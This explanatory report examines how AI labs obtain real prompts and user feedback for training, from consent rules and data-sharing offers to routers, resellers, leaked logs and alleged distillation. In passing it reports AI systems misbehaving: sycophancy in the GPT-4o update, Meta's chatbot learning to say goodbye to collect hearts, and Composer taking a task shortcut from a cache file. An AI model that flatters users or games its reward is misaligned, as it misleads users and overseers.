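Using the complaints raised scores on the easy test but lowered them sharply on the hard one, WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because WildBench requests are more explicit, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows explicit requests less closely. Concentrating on conversations that had gone badly didn't help on WildBench either, and training on new answers to a random sample of conversations gave slightly better scores.

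Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the model judges are to blame for such results. They asked models to revise 1,000 answers that real users had complained about. When shown the complaint, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 89% of the problems instead of 70%, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 53% instead of 26%. But when only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a strong model judge preferred that revision in only 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's.

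Complaints evidently contain information that models miss, but this doesn't settle the dispute. The experiment revised individual answers but didn't train a model. Another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments on the real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only 47.9% of complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, someone who gets a pasta recipe might reasonably complain that it should be vegan, but a model that learned from this complaint would give vegan recipes to people who hadn't asked for them.

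Kleine Buening and colleagues use the next message to find which parts of the original answer were at fault. For each token, they calculate

log p(token | conversation, next message) − log p(token | conversation).

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer, gets a whole sentence, and complains. After seeing the complaint, the model might give the first unnecessary word a probability of 2% instead of 20%. The log probability changes by log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely in response to similar requests. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing.

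They trained Qwen3-8B on the 14,000 selected conversations. Its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, with small gains in mathematics, coding and knowledge. A random WildChat sample of the same size gave smaller gains on the first two tests and a slight loss in mathematics and coding. When they instead trained the smaller Qwen3-4B to copy the answers in the selected logs, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. The answers came from old models and had often disappointed the user, which made them far less useful for training here than the users' reactions.

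### Approval and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, showed how badly users' approval can mislead a lab. The updated model, released on 24 and 25 April, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

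According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. But the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI called its assessment early, so nobody outside the company can say how much the buttons contributed.

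The checks before release failed in a similar way. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. Its A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and approval ratings are unlikely to reveal that a model has learned to seek too much approval. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its release process.

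Meta measured this trade-off in its chatbot (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users could attach a heart to an answer, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The team trained a model to predict hearts and added its score to Meta's existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, with either a small or a large weight. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the large one by 28%. The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and by 16% with the large one.

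Users often leave a heart when saying goodbye, and the models learned to say goodbye more often. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the large one. In some conversations, the model with the large weight said goodbye at every turn while the user was still typing. Hearts were also concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a lab that trained on them would learn mainly from a few uses and from the small minority of users who react.

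### Tasks that never reach the log

Users tend to give an assistant tasks it already does well, and training on their logs can reinforce that habit. Suppose developers have equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and give the assistant 90% of the easy ones but only 5% of the hard ones. Hard tasks are then half of their work but about 5% of the log. A lab that trained on the same mix would include few hard tasks, so its model would stay poor at them and developers would still have no reason to assign them. Selecting requests that the model fails helps only with tasks that somebody has already tried.

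But users grow more ambitious, and Cursor has rebuilt CursorBench several times to keep up. Tasks in the third version require changes to more than twice as many files and lines as tasks in earlier versions. Developers have also begun to delegate jobs such as monitoring experiments and analysing data. A log from a year ago therefore reflects what people expected of the models available then. Jin and colleagues give the same warning about their WildChat figures.

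According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model began to get most of its training problems right, so the company selected and created harder ones during training. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a project with many tests, and Composer has to restore it. The existing tests check the result.

Cursor says it handles trillions of tokens of real use, yet it still had to create many of its hardest training tasks. This is good evidence against treating logs as irreplaceable, since a rival with no users could make similar tasks from public code. However, these tasks need close supervision. Composer, Cursor's model, once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file instead of working out what the function should do.

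### Approval by users who can't see the result

A developer who accepts the invoice fix has probably checked that one total is right, but the program may still handle refunds incorrectly. Acceptance shows only that an answer looked good enough at the time, since users can't object to faults they don't notice.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a model trains every night on the attempts that users seemed happy with. The models were very small (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters), and software simulated the users. In one set of tasks, customers could see the conversation but not the database that the agent was supposed to change. A separate model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. In shopping tasks, a higher share of failures among the selected attempts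 strongly predicted worse performance after two weeks (rank correlation −0.81 across 97 runs). Larger models might cope better with bad training examples, but a larger model reading the same thanks would have no more information about the database than the customer had.

Reactions are much more useful when the user knows what is wrong. Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed out faulty steps in mathematical solutions, and training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the simulated users took their comments from human checks of every step, and many real people who ask for help with a mathematics problem couldn't say which step was wrong. Han and colleagues found the same weakness in Meta's heart-predicting model, which was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

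Cursor measures whether an edit stays in the codebase, which is a better signal than immediate acceptance because developers often remove code that breaks. But code can also stay because nobody has run it. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback, because users will judge a complete result. That depends on whether users check the result, and someone who comes back to thousands of changed lines may check very little.

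### Reactions to the new model

A rival that buys logs can see how people reacted to the old model's answers, but not how they would react to the different answers its own trained model gives. Cursor can see how users react to a new version by releasing it to the same group a few hours later. It can also divide users at random between the old and new versions, which shows whether the new model caused the improvement or the users had easier work that day.

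Bought logs also fit the training methods less well. An exact version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' method needs answers from the model being trained, or at least the probabilities that the original model gave to each token. WildChat contains neither, so they used an approximation. It still produced gains, so old logs from another company's model can be useful, though only for a limited kind of improvement.

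A buyer might try to predict the missing reactions. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their model's predictions and the hearts that ten versions of Meta's chatbot had received, but none of the ten had been trained to collect hearts. When the team did train for them, the goodbyes appeared, and Meta could see from its A/B test that it had gone too far. A buyer without users would have only the predicted score, which rises both when the chatbot improves and when it learns a trick for getting hearts.

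Labs need fewer users for such tests when people react more often. Hearts are so rare that with a million prompts per version, Meta's 9.7% gain was only just statistically significant. With 100,000 prompts per version, even the 28% gain would not have been significant by the usual standard. Developers press Tab to accept a suggestion far more often. If they accept 30% of suggestions, about 500 suggestions per version would usually be enough to detect a 28% improvement. A small company with a coding product could run that test in a day, although training on live reactions takes far more data than measuring their effect.

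## Lawful sources of realistic prompts

Only a company with a live product can see how users react to its newest model, but a lab can get prompts in other ways. It can offer a model for free through a router, ask people for their old chats, download public collections, or pay people to write new tasks. Large numbers of prompts are fairly easy to get, though prompts from people doing confidential work for an employer are much harder to obtain.

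### A lab's own users

The companies with the most popular assistants have the largest supply of user prompts. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October. If OpenAI could train on the chats of only 5% of its users, and each sent one message a week, it would collect 60 million prompts a week.

Most big assistants' rules let the company train on an individual's chats unless that person objects, but on a business customer's data only if the business agrees. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that ChatGPT's personal plans share data by default. The Gemini app's Keep Activity setting controls training, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The makers of coding tools make a similar distinction, as Cursor's *Privacy and data* and JetBrains' *Product Data Collection FAQ* show.

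| Assistant | Use that may go into training | Use left out by default |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Free, Plus and Pro, unless the user opts out | Business, Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and the API |
| Claude, including Claude Code | Free, Pro and Max, if the training setting is on | Team, Enterprise, government, education and the API |
| Gemini app | Personal accounts with Keep Activity on | Business, education and public-sector accounts |
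| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro and Pro+, unless the user opts out | Business and Enterprise |
| Cursor | Accounts with privacy mode off | Teams, which start with privacy mode on |
| JetBrains | Non-commercial licences | All other licences |

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) set out its current rule, adopted in August 2025. Existing users had until 8 October to decide whether the company could train on their new chats and coding sessions, and they had to choose in order to keep using Claude. Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if users switched the setting on. Anthropic hasn't published how many users agree, so outsiders can't estimate how much data it gets.

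The companies also keep the data for different lengths of time. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days otherwise. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, but keeps chats for up to three years if human reviewers have read them. Google's reviewers also suggest better responses, which the company uses to improve its models. This gives Google real prompts with corrected answers, a combination that Ma and colleagues' experiment suggests is valuable.

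For personal use, OpenAI and Google don't train on temporary chats, and Anthropic doesn't train on conversations that the user has deleted. People probably use these options most for embarrassing or sensitive subjects, so even a lab with a billion users will have gaps in its data on those subjects.

### Work under business contracts

Whether a lab may train on a task depends much more on the user's account than on the task. If the developer with the rounding bug uses a Claude Max account with the training setting on, Anthropic may train on the session. If the developer uses an employer's Enterprise account instead, Anthropic may train on the session only if the employer has volunteered its data.

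The amount of use excluded from training is very large. OpenAI's API alone averaged about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, and OpenAI trains on none of that by default. It separately excludes ChatGPT for Healthcare, which covers much of the work that hospitals do with the assistant. Google needs permission to train on what its business customers' employees type into Gemini, or on the documents Gemini reads to answer them.

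No lab publishes the share of professional use that it can train on. The work available for training probably includes a lot of programming by freelancers and small companies, many of whom use personal plans, but very little from banks, hospitals or large employers. Some employees use personal accounts at work, which can make their work available for training, but employers are trying to stop this. For example, Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they turn training off and get written approval first.

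A lab can learn something from business customers without training on their text. Google doesn't train the models behind its business products on those customers' feedback, but it analyses the feedback for trends and uses those trends to set priorities. If many accountants complained about reconciling invoices, Google could commission training tasks of that kind, though they wouldn't include the accountants' private spreadsheets.

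A company can also collect data from its own staff. GitHub reports that training on data from Microsoft employees' use of Copilot brought "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. It gives no figures, and it published the claim while asking customers to share their data, so this is weak evidence about the size of the gain. But it shows that a lab can obtain professional coding sessions without outside users. Few labs have a workforce as large or varied as Microsoft's, and even GitHub wanted customer data to cover a more diverse range of uses.

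### Paying customers to share

Labs have begun to offer business customers money or free use in exchange for their logs. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes a Contributor Tier for its API, with discounts of up to 50% on selected models, including Gemini 4 Argon. Developers can also share chosen sets of logs without enrolling. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* already let the company use content from its free developer services to improve its products.

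According to *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, OpenAI gives some organisations up to 1 million free tokens a day on large models and 10 million on small ones for traffic they share. Customers on lower spending tiers get a quarter as much. Enterprise customers and those who have asked OpenAI to keep no data can't share their inputs and outputs this way.

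Organisations that use Claude Code through Anthropic's API can join a programme to share their sessions with the company. According to Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*, the company keeps everything the model receives and produces in those sessions for up to two years. It informs everyone in the organisation, so a manager can't enrol developers secretly. Until July 2025, Anthropic offered a discount on tokens for joining.

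These offers imply a rough price for a session. Suppose a coding session contains 46 requests of 20,000 tokens each, with about one request for each tool call in the average session that Richards and colleagues collected. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, the session's 920,000 tokens would cost $1.84. The table shows what each offer would be worth to the customer, ignoring output tokens and the discounts that developers give for repeated text.

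| Offer | Terms | Value of one session |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter's data discount | 1% off | $0.02 |
| Google's Contributor Tier | Up to 50% off | Up to $0.92 |
| OpenAI's free tokens for large models | Up to 1 million tokens a day | $1.84, for one session a day |

Even the more generous offers are cheap. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a single human example costs $1.30, and these sessions contain far more. But most sessions make poor training material. If only 3% were suitable, about the share of WildChat that Kleine Buening and colleagues selected, a suitable session would cost Google up to $31, not including the cost of any environment.

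Paying more won't necessarily bring in the missing professional work. Google and OpenAI both ask customers not to share confidential or proprietary information, so a company that handles little else can't usefully take part. Private documents and code are also the hardest material for models to invent, so the offers tend to attract work that a lab could most easily get elsewhere.

### Routers and unnamed models

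OpenRouter's traffic grew from just over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025 to more than 10 trillion by August 2026, when OpenRouter announced it was joining the payments company Stripe (OpenRouter, 2026). That is more than OpenAI's entire API was handling in October 2025. But a lab can't buy this traffic, because OpenRouter doesn't store most of the text and uses the data from customers who accept its 1% discount to improve its own product.

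A lab can get prompts by offering a model on OpenRouter, since the company that runs a model receives the requests. The lab may train on them if its terms allow this and the customer hasn't objected. OpenRouter lets customers avoid providers that train on prompts, with separate settings for free and paid models. However, providers haven't always followed their stated data policies.

New or little-known developers can attract users with a free, unnamed model. Under OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement*, users get access in exchange for their prompts and answers. If a model's listing states that this data will be used for training, the developer receives the full text, with a scrambled identifier in place of the user's name. The developer may use the text only to train, evaluate and improve that model. Unless a successor counts as the same model, the developer can't add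 the prompts to a permanent collection, as a lab can with chats from its own app.

Several well-known models first appeared on OpenRouter under other names. OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* (2026) identifies the model of that name as an early version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, and lists others that became Mistral Large 3, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each carried a notice that the provider logged prompts and might use them to improve the model. Van Hautte had expected Mistral to lose out for lack of users, but releasing a model this way let it collect prompts from OpenRouter's users.

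OpenAI's participation suggests that collecting prompts wasn't always the main reason to take part. It already had hundreds of millions of users, so it may have been more interested in unbiased feedback from developers who didn't know whose model they were using. Ox Alpha, which appeared in August 2026, is a clearer example. According to OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha*, the model's developer retained prompts but did not use them for training.

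Ox Alpha's traffic also gives an idea of how much data a free model can collect. The five apps that sent it the most traffic, including Claude Code, accounted for about 5.6 billion tokens on its listing. At 920,000 tokens each, that would be about 6,000 coding sessions, about a third of the number in Baumann and colleagues' public collection. The true number could be quite different, because some of the apps do more than coding. Since people can run Claude Code with another company's model, a rival can receive requests in exactly the form that Anthropic's agent produces.

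The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* reports that OpenCode, a coding agent, also offered the model free for a week and put its provider's capacity at 100 trillion tokens a day, about ten times OpenRouter's entire traffic. If processing a million tokens cost 10 cents, running at full capacity would cost $10 million a day. Offering a free model is therefore a practical way to collect prompts mainly for labs with spare chips, which many independent Chinese labs don't have.

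Such models are also unlikely to attract much confidential work. OpenRouter's agreement forbids users to submit health, financial or other sensitive information. The Next Web points out that European data protection law requires businesses to have a contract with a named company, which they can't have when the developer is anonymous. Many people who try a free, unnamed model are probably testing it, so their prompts may resemble the riddles that visitors repeat on Chatbot Arena more than the work they do every day.

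### Chats that users bring with them

A rival can also lawfully obtain another lab's logs from that lab's users. ChatGPT and Claude let people download their chat history, and Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to upload the file to Gemini. Users can upload up to five files a day, each as large as 5 gigabytes. Google uses the imported chats to improve its services, including by training models.

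This source is unusual because it contains years of requests to a competitor's assistant, including those from before the user tried Gemini. Google's rules don't distinguish the user's prompts from the other assistant's answers, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to build competing models. The import is available only to adults with personal accounts, and not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Google hasn't published how many people have used it. Its users are probably switching assistants. Some will have switched because the old one failed at their tasks, which would make their chats more useful for finding difficult requests.

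A lab without a popular app could pay people for the same files. Rutgers University's panel shows that many people are willing to share their conversations, at least with academic researchers. Developers have even more to offer, because Claude Code keeps full session transcripts on their computers for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. A buyer could avoid training on a competitor's outputs by keeping the prompts and discarding Claude's answers. Developers would still need permission to share code that belonged to an employer.

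### Public collections

Any lab can download real conversations without recruiting anyone. The main collections come from websites that offered free access to chatbots in return for permission to publish the conversations.

| Collection | Size | Period | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations | April to August 2023 | Its own agreement, which forbids passing the data on |
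| Chatbot Arena conversations | 33,000 comparisons | April to June 2023 | Free use of prompts with credit; non-commercial use of answers |
| WildChat, first full release | About 1 million conversations | April 2023 to May 2024 | Free use with credit |
| WildChat, enlarged release | More than 3 million conversations | April 2023 to mid-2025 | Free use with credit |
| Arena human preferences | About 140,000 comparisons | 2025 | Free use of prompts with credit; answers under each developer's terms |

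A lab will usually want a current model to answer the prompts again, so licences for the original answers matter less than they seem to. The age of the prompts is a bigger problem for coding than for chat, because most of these collections date from before people routinely handed whole projects to an agent. Seegmiller and Preum found that outdated prompts did little harm, but they tested only chat requests.

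Newer collections partly fill this gap. Richards and colleagues' collection alone has far more agent sessions than most labs could turn into training tasks. Because the sessions come from public projects, a lab can often recover the code as well as the conversation, which makes an environment easier to build. If a reseller offered sessions from similar open-source work, a buyer would be paying for something it could mostly get free.

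These collections leave out work that companies keep private, and they include only people who were willing to be recorded. WildChat users accepted that strangers might read their chats in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models, and few lawyers would share a client's contract on those terms.

### Contractors, environments and simulated users

A lab that can't collect prompts from users can pay people to write them. At $1.30 each, a million human-written examples would cost $1.3 million, a small sum for a lab that trains large models. Chinese labs may find good examples harder to buy, at least until their new suppliers mature.

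The quality of bought prompts depends on what the lab asks for. A contractor told to invent a request about invoices starts with an answer in mind, much like a model writing a synthetic prompt. The lab could instead pay an accountant to use its assistant for a month of actual work. The accountant's requests would be real, with omissions and corrections, but the accountant's clients would have to consent. If they refused, the accountant could recreate the work with invented companies and figures. Those prompts wouldn't be strictly real, but they could preserve many details that an outsider wouldn't think to include.

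For coding agents, a lab can start from public code instead of user requests. The lab in the *Laguna* report kept between 13% and 25% of its code changes as tasks, a far higher yield than 3% of chat conversations, and each task comes with a test. But the task descriptions come from developers, who usually explain a problem more fully than a user who types "totals are off by a cent again".

Experts can supply harder tasks with more careful grading, as Surge AI's experts did. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning better than most logs do, but a specification detailed enough to grade against is also more detailed than a normal request. A lab could show the model only a short request and have a simulated user reveal the rest of the specification when asked.

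Simulated users make this possible, but Naous and colleagues had to train theirs on WildChat to make them behave realistically. A lab therefore needs some real conversations to build good simulated users, but it doesn't need exclusive ones. It is harder to tell whether the simulation is accurate for a profession that rarely appears in public chats. The lab would probably learn more by hiring a few hundred people from that profession for a short trial than by buying another million casual conversations.

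### The part that needs many users

A funded lab can therefore obtain most common types of request without a large user base. Public collections cover everyday chat and open-source programming, and contractors can cover known kinds of professional work. Having a billion users only makes these requests cheaper to collect.

Rare requests are different, because nobody can commission a task they don't know exists. Suppose one request in 10 million concerns repairing the control software of old knitting machines. A public collection of a million requests has about a 10% chance of containing an example. A lab that collects 60 million prompts a week would expect six a week, or more than 300 a year. One such type of request barely matters to a lab's average user, but if there are millions of types, together they could make up a noticeable share of use. The value of an exclusive supply then depends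 on how well a model trained on common tasks performs on rare ones, which none of the experiments so far has measured.

Companies with many users are also the first to see changes in what people ask for. When a better model leads users to try bigger tasks, the company can collect those requests within hours. A rival has to wait for a public collection of prompts, or guess what people will want and hire contractors to try it. This advantage may last only months, but one lab's lead over another is often no longer than that.

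The advantage from usage logs doesn't extend to the confidential work of large companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic handle much of that work, but under their default terms they can't train on it. They have to ask customers to volunteer, hire experts or recreate the tasks, much as a lab without users would. They know their customers better and have more money to spend, but on some of the most valuable professional tasks, their logs give them less of a head start than you might expect from their number of users.

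## Resold access, rerouted traffic and leaked logs

The lawful supply of prompts mainly lacks confidential work, but a good deal of that work passes through servers where someone could copy it without permission. A rival lab benefits only if someone collects the logs and the lab obtains them, usually by buying them, and trains on them. The evidence that people collect logs is strong. Most of the evidence for the later steps comes from Anthropic, which sees much of the traffic but also competes with the labs it accuses.

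### What resellers sell

Resellers in China usually charge 70% to 90% less for Claude than Anthropic does. Qian (2026) describes three ways they make money, which Chinese developers call "one fish, three meals". They mark up access they got cheaply, cheat customers by supplying a weaker model or overcounting tokens, and sell the logs. Qian doubts that the first two could support prices of 10% or even 5% of the official rate, so she takes seriously developers' claims that the real profit comes from the logs.

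Low prices are weaker evidence of log sales than they seem, because resellers rarely pay full price for access. Some of their accounts cost almost nothing because somebody paid with a stolen card. The earlier example of a coding session with 920,000 tokens cost $1.84 at a hypothetical official price. A reseller that paid that price and charged 10% of it, or 18 cents, would have to sell the log for $1.66 to break even. A reseller that gets its access for 5% of the official price makes a profit at 10% without selling any logs.

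Qian calls systematic log sales unverified, but later in the same article says the data "demonstrably enters downstream markets". Her most concrete example is several datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They contain Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning and have no clear source. Anyone with access to Claude could have made them from their own prompts, so they don't show that a reseller sold its customers' sessions.

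Enough resellers exist to supply such a trade. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, published in October 2026, describes an ordinary office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to American models. Chainalysis surveyed 100 resellers for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise in the days after an American lab releases a model. This suggests that customers want the newest model, but nobody can tell from the payments what happens to the logs.

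A buyer of logs also can't be sure which model wrote the answers. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers by researchers at CISPA, a German security institute. A model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, while the one Google supplied scored almost 84%. Someone who pays for Claude's answers may therefore get those of a much weaker model. This fraud matters less to a buyer who wants prompts, since the developer's first request is the same whichever model answers it.

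Some of the prompts may not be real either. Anthropic reported in February that one reseller network carried labs' distillation traffic alongside requests from unrelated customers. A lab that bought that network's logs could pay for thousands of copies of another lab's prompt template.

But for a Chinese lab, resold sessions have an advantage over logs from Anthropic's own customers, because they come from people in China. Seegmiller and Preum found that models did badly when trained on prompts from the wrong region, which would be much less of a problem with a local reseller's logs. Qian's list of customers includes students, professors, tech workers, and companies that send their internal work through resellers. Public collections and data-sharing discounts mostly miss that kind of internal work.

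### Six terabytes of sessions

In September 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou reported finding sensitive credentials in about 6 terabytes of sessions from a Chinese router, including some sessions with Claude. It isn't clear how he got the data. The headline of Dexter's report, *Исследователь купил 6 ТБ данных Anthropic Claude с китайского LLM-маршрутизатора* (2026), says he bought it, but the article says only that it came from the router and gives neither a price nor a seller. *“中转站6TB”泄露* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, calls it a leak and treats the story as a claim circulating among engineers.

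If Shou bought the sessions, at least one router, or someone with access to its data, sells them to outsiders. If he found them on an unprotected server, we know only that the router kept them.

According to Huxiu, the credentials included keys, settings for private networks and tokens for code-hosting services. Huxiu reported that they were enough to take over internal systems at seven national research institutions and 19 technology companies, including Huawei, Xiaomi, the carmaker NIO and the AI lab MiniMax. If that is right, people with access to those systems were sending their work through a router that stored it. An agent can pick up a password by reading a settings file, without its user noticing.

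At about four bytes per token, which is typical of English text and code, six terabytes would be 1.5 trillion tokens. Most of them would be repeats, because a coding agent resends its whole conversation to the model at every step. The company Security Arsenal describes a decoy server that received a request from a real coding agent. The request contained the conversation history, a file listing, directory paths and the agent's full list of tools.

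The amount of repetition is easy to estimate. Suppose a session starts with S tokens of standing instructions and tool definitions, and each step adds a tokens of new material. After n requests, a log that stores every request in full contains

nS + a × n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

The Claude Code request that Paixão and colleagues intercepted had about 74,000 characters, or roughly 18,500 tokens. With 46 requests in a session and an assumed 1,000 new tokens per step, the log would contain about 1.9 million tokens, of which only 45,000, or 2.4%, would be new material from that session. The rest would be repeated conversation and Anthropic's instructions. The share of new material shrinks in longer sessions, because the amount of repeated conversation grows with the square of the number of requests.

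If all 6 terabytes consisted of such sessions, the data would contain about 800,000 of them and 36 billion tokens of new material, mostly code, tool results and Claude's answers. If developers typed five messages of 30 tokens in each session, they would have written 120 million tokens in all, less than one ten-thousandth of the 6 terabytes. Images or compressed files would change these figures, but a buyer should still price such data by the session rather than by the terabyte.

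Even so, 800,000 sessions would be more than Richards and colleagues collected from public projects. If 3% made suitable training tasks, as in the WildChat experiment, a lab would have 24,000 tasks. Building environments for them would cost $12 million at $500 each, the hypothetical price used earlier. The price of the logs might hardly matter by comparison, unless the lab only wanted to imitate the answers.

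### A named buyer

In September, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought transcripts of users' exchanges with Claude from data vendors and fed them into its distillation pipeline. The users had reached Claude through other companies' apps or routers, which logged the exchanges and sold them. This was the first specific allegation to cover the whole route from a user's request to a rival's training data.

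Anthropic may have seen this case in unusual detail, because SenseTime also used Claude to write the pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. Engineers who ask Claude for help with a data pipeline usually have to show it the code. But Anthropic doesn't name the vendors or say how many transcripts SenseTime bought, what it paid, or whether its models improved. And since SenseTime was distilling Claude, it may have wanted Claude's answers and cared little about who wrote the prompts.

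Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of setting up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from Chinese developers, including MiniMax. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect exchanges for training. The evidence for that motive is circumstantial, since a reseller can also be a profitable business.

If the inference is right, it is better evidence about the value of real prompts than SenseTime's purchase. In February Anthropic had attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, with prompts that looked nothing like ordinary use. A lab that could already get answers to millions of its own prompts wouldn't need a reseller to get more answers. The reseller would also give it other people's requests, along with their code and corrections, and the customers would pay part of the cost.

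### From written prompts to customers' requests

In its February report, Anthropic described labs sending templates to Claude, and attributed over 3.4 million of the more than 16 million exchanges to Moonshot. In its September report, it also accused labs of sending Claude their own customers' requests. The table gives the volumes that Anthropic attributed to each lab in September. Zhipu is the Beijing company known abroad as Z.ai.

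| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Where the requests came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Not stated; targets included coding and long agent tasks |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Partly Moonshot's customers |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Partly DeepSeek's customers |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Mostly Claude's reasoning, sent back for cleaning |
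| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Xiaomi's customers |

Moonshot's customers believed they were using its Kimi model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of their requests to Claude in one ten-day period, showed them Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did much the same with selected customers using coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenCode. Xiaomi instead answered its customers with its own MiMo models, stored the sessions, and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data.

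These totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure, but only about 0.4% of them clearly came from customers. Those are Moonshot's 300,000 forwarded requests and Xiaomi's 400,000. The true share is higher, because this count leaves out DeepSeek's customer requests and any that Moonshot forwarded at other times, and Anthropic doesn't give numbers for either. Moonshot's 30,000 forwarded requests a day would have been about 12% of its average daily traffic to Claude.

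The number of separate tasks is even smaller. If every forwarded Kimi request came from a coding session of 46 requests, there would be only about 6,500 sessions. That is similar to the rough estimate for the free Ox Alpha model and far fewer than in Richards and colleagues' public collection.

Moonshot and DeepSeek already had these prompts from their customers and got the answers from Claude. This fits the view of Anthropic and CNAS that a stronger model's answers are the scarce resource. It fits poorly with Xu's explanation that labs distil because they lack data from real use, particularly as Alibaba has plenty of such data and allegedly ran the largest campaign.

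Still, the labs chose real requests, even though templates had worked for them in February. Convenience may be part of the reason. A customer's request is free, comes with the files and earlier conversation attached, and matches the work that the lab's model will have to do. A lab could prefer real requests for these reasons without believing that they are irreplaceable.

Forwarding requests live also captures the user's reaction to Claude's answer, which replaying old sessions can't do. If Claude rounds the invoice incorrectly and the developer objects, Moonshot can store the objection along with the mistake. In Xiaomi's replayed sessions, the developer's next message still refers to whatever MiMo did. But Anthropic doesn't allege that Moonshot trained on reactions, and Moonshot may simply have wanted to give customers better answers or use fewer of its own chips.

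### Xiaomi's free trial

Xiaomi's case comes closest to showing a lab paying for real prompts. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered MiMo-V2-Pro for free, and then extended the offer, to collect requests from developers abroad and replay them to Claude. Developers who tried Hunter Alpha, an early version of the same model, had agreed to some logging, but probably not to Xiaomi sending their sessions to another company.

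Anthropic's evidence for the motive is that most of the replaying began just as the free trial was ending. A lab that had collected the data for some other reason would also naturally start using it then. Companies offer free trials to win customers, and Xiaomi was a newcomer trying to attract developers.

According to Anthropic, Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct developers' environments from the session transcripts, turn long conversations into cleaner exchanges, and judge the quality of answers. Xiaomi used the results for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An easy way to rebuild environments would make stored sessions much more valuable. Anthropic doesn't state how many environments Claude rebuilt or how many worked.

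Xiaomi also had Claude invent both sides of conversations between a developer and a model. It had collected its customers' prompts from a popular free trial, but evidently didn't consider them sufficient. Zhipu likewise had Claude write tasks, with solutions and tests. Labs with access to both real and synthetic prompts seem to use both, which is a reason to doubt that either kind can replace the other.

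The sessions contained confidential work that labs can rarely train on. Anthropic found names, contact details and company data from hundreds of Xiaomi's users in at least a dozen languages. One Moonshot customer was building an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company, and the requests exposed code and working credentials from several firms. A DeepSeek customer submitted the specifications and strategic aims of a technology company's main AI programme.

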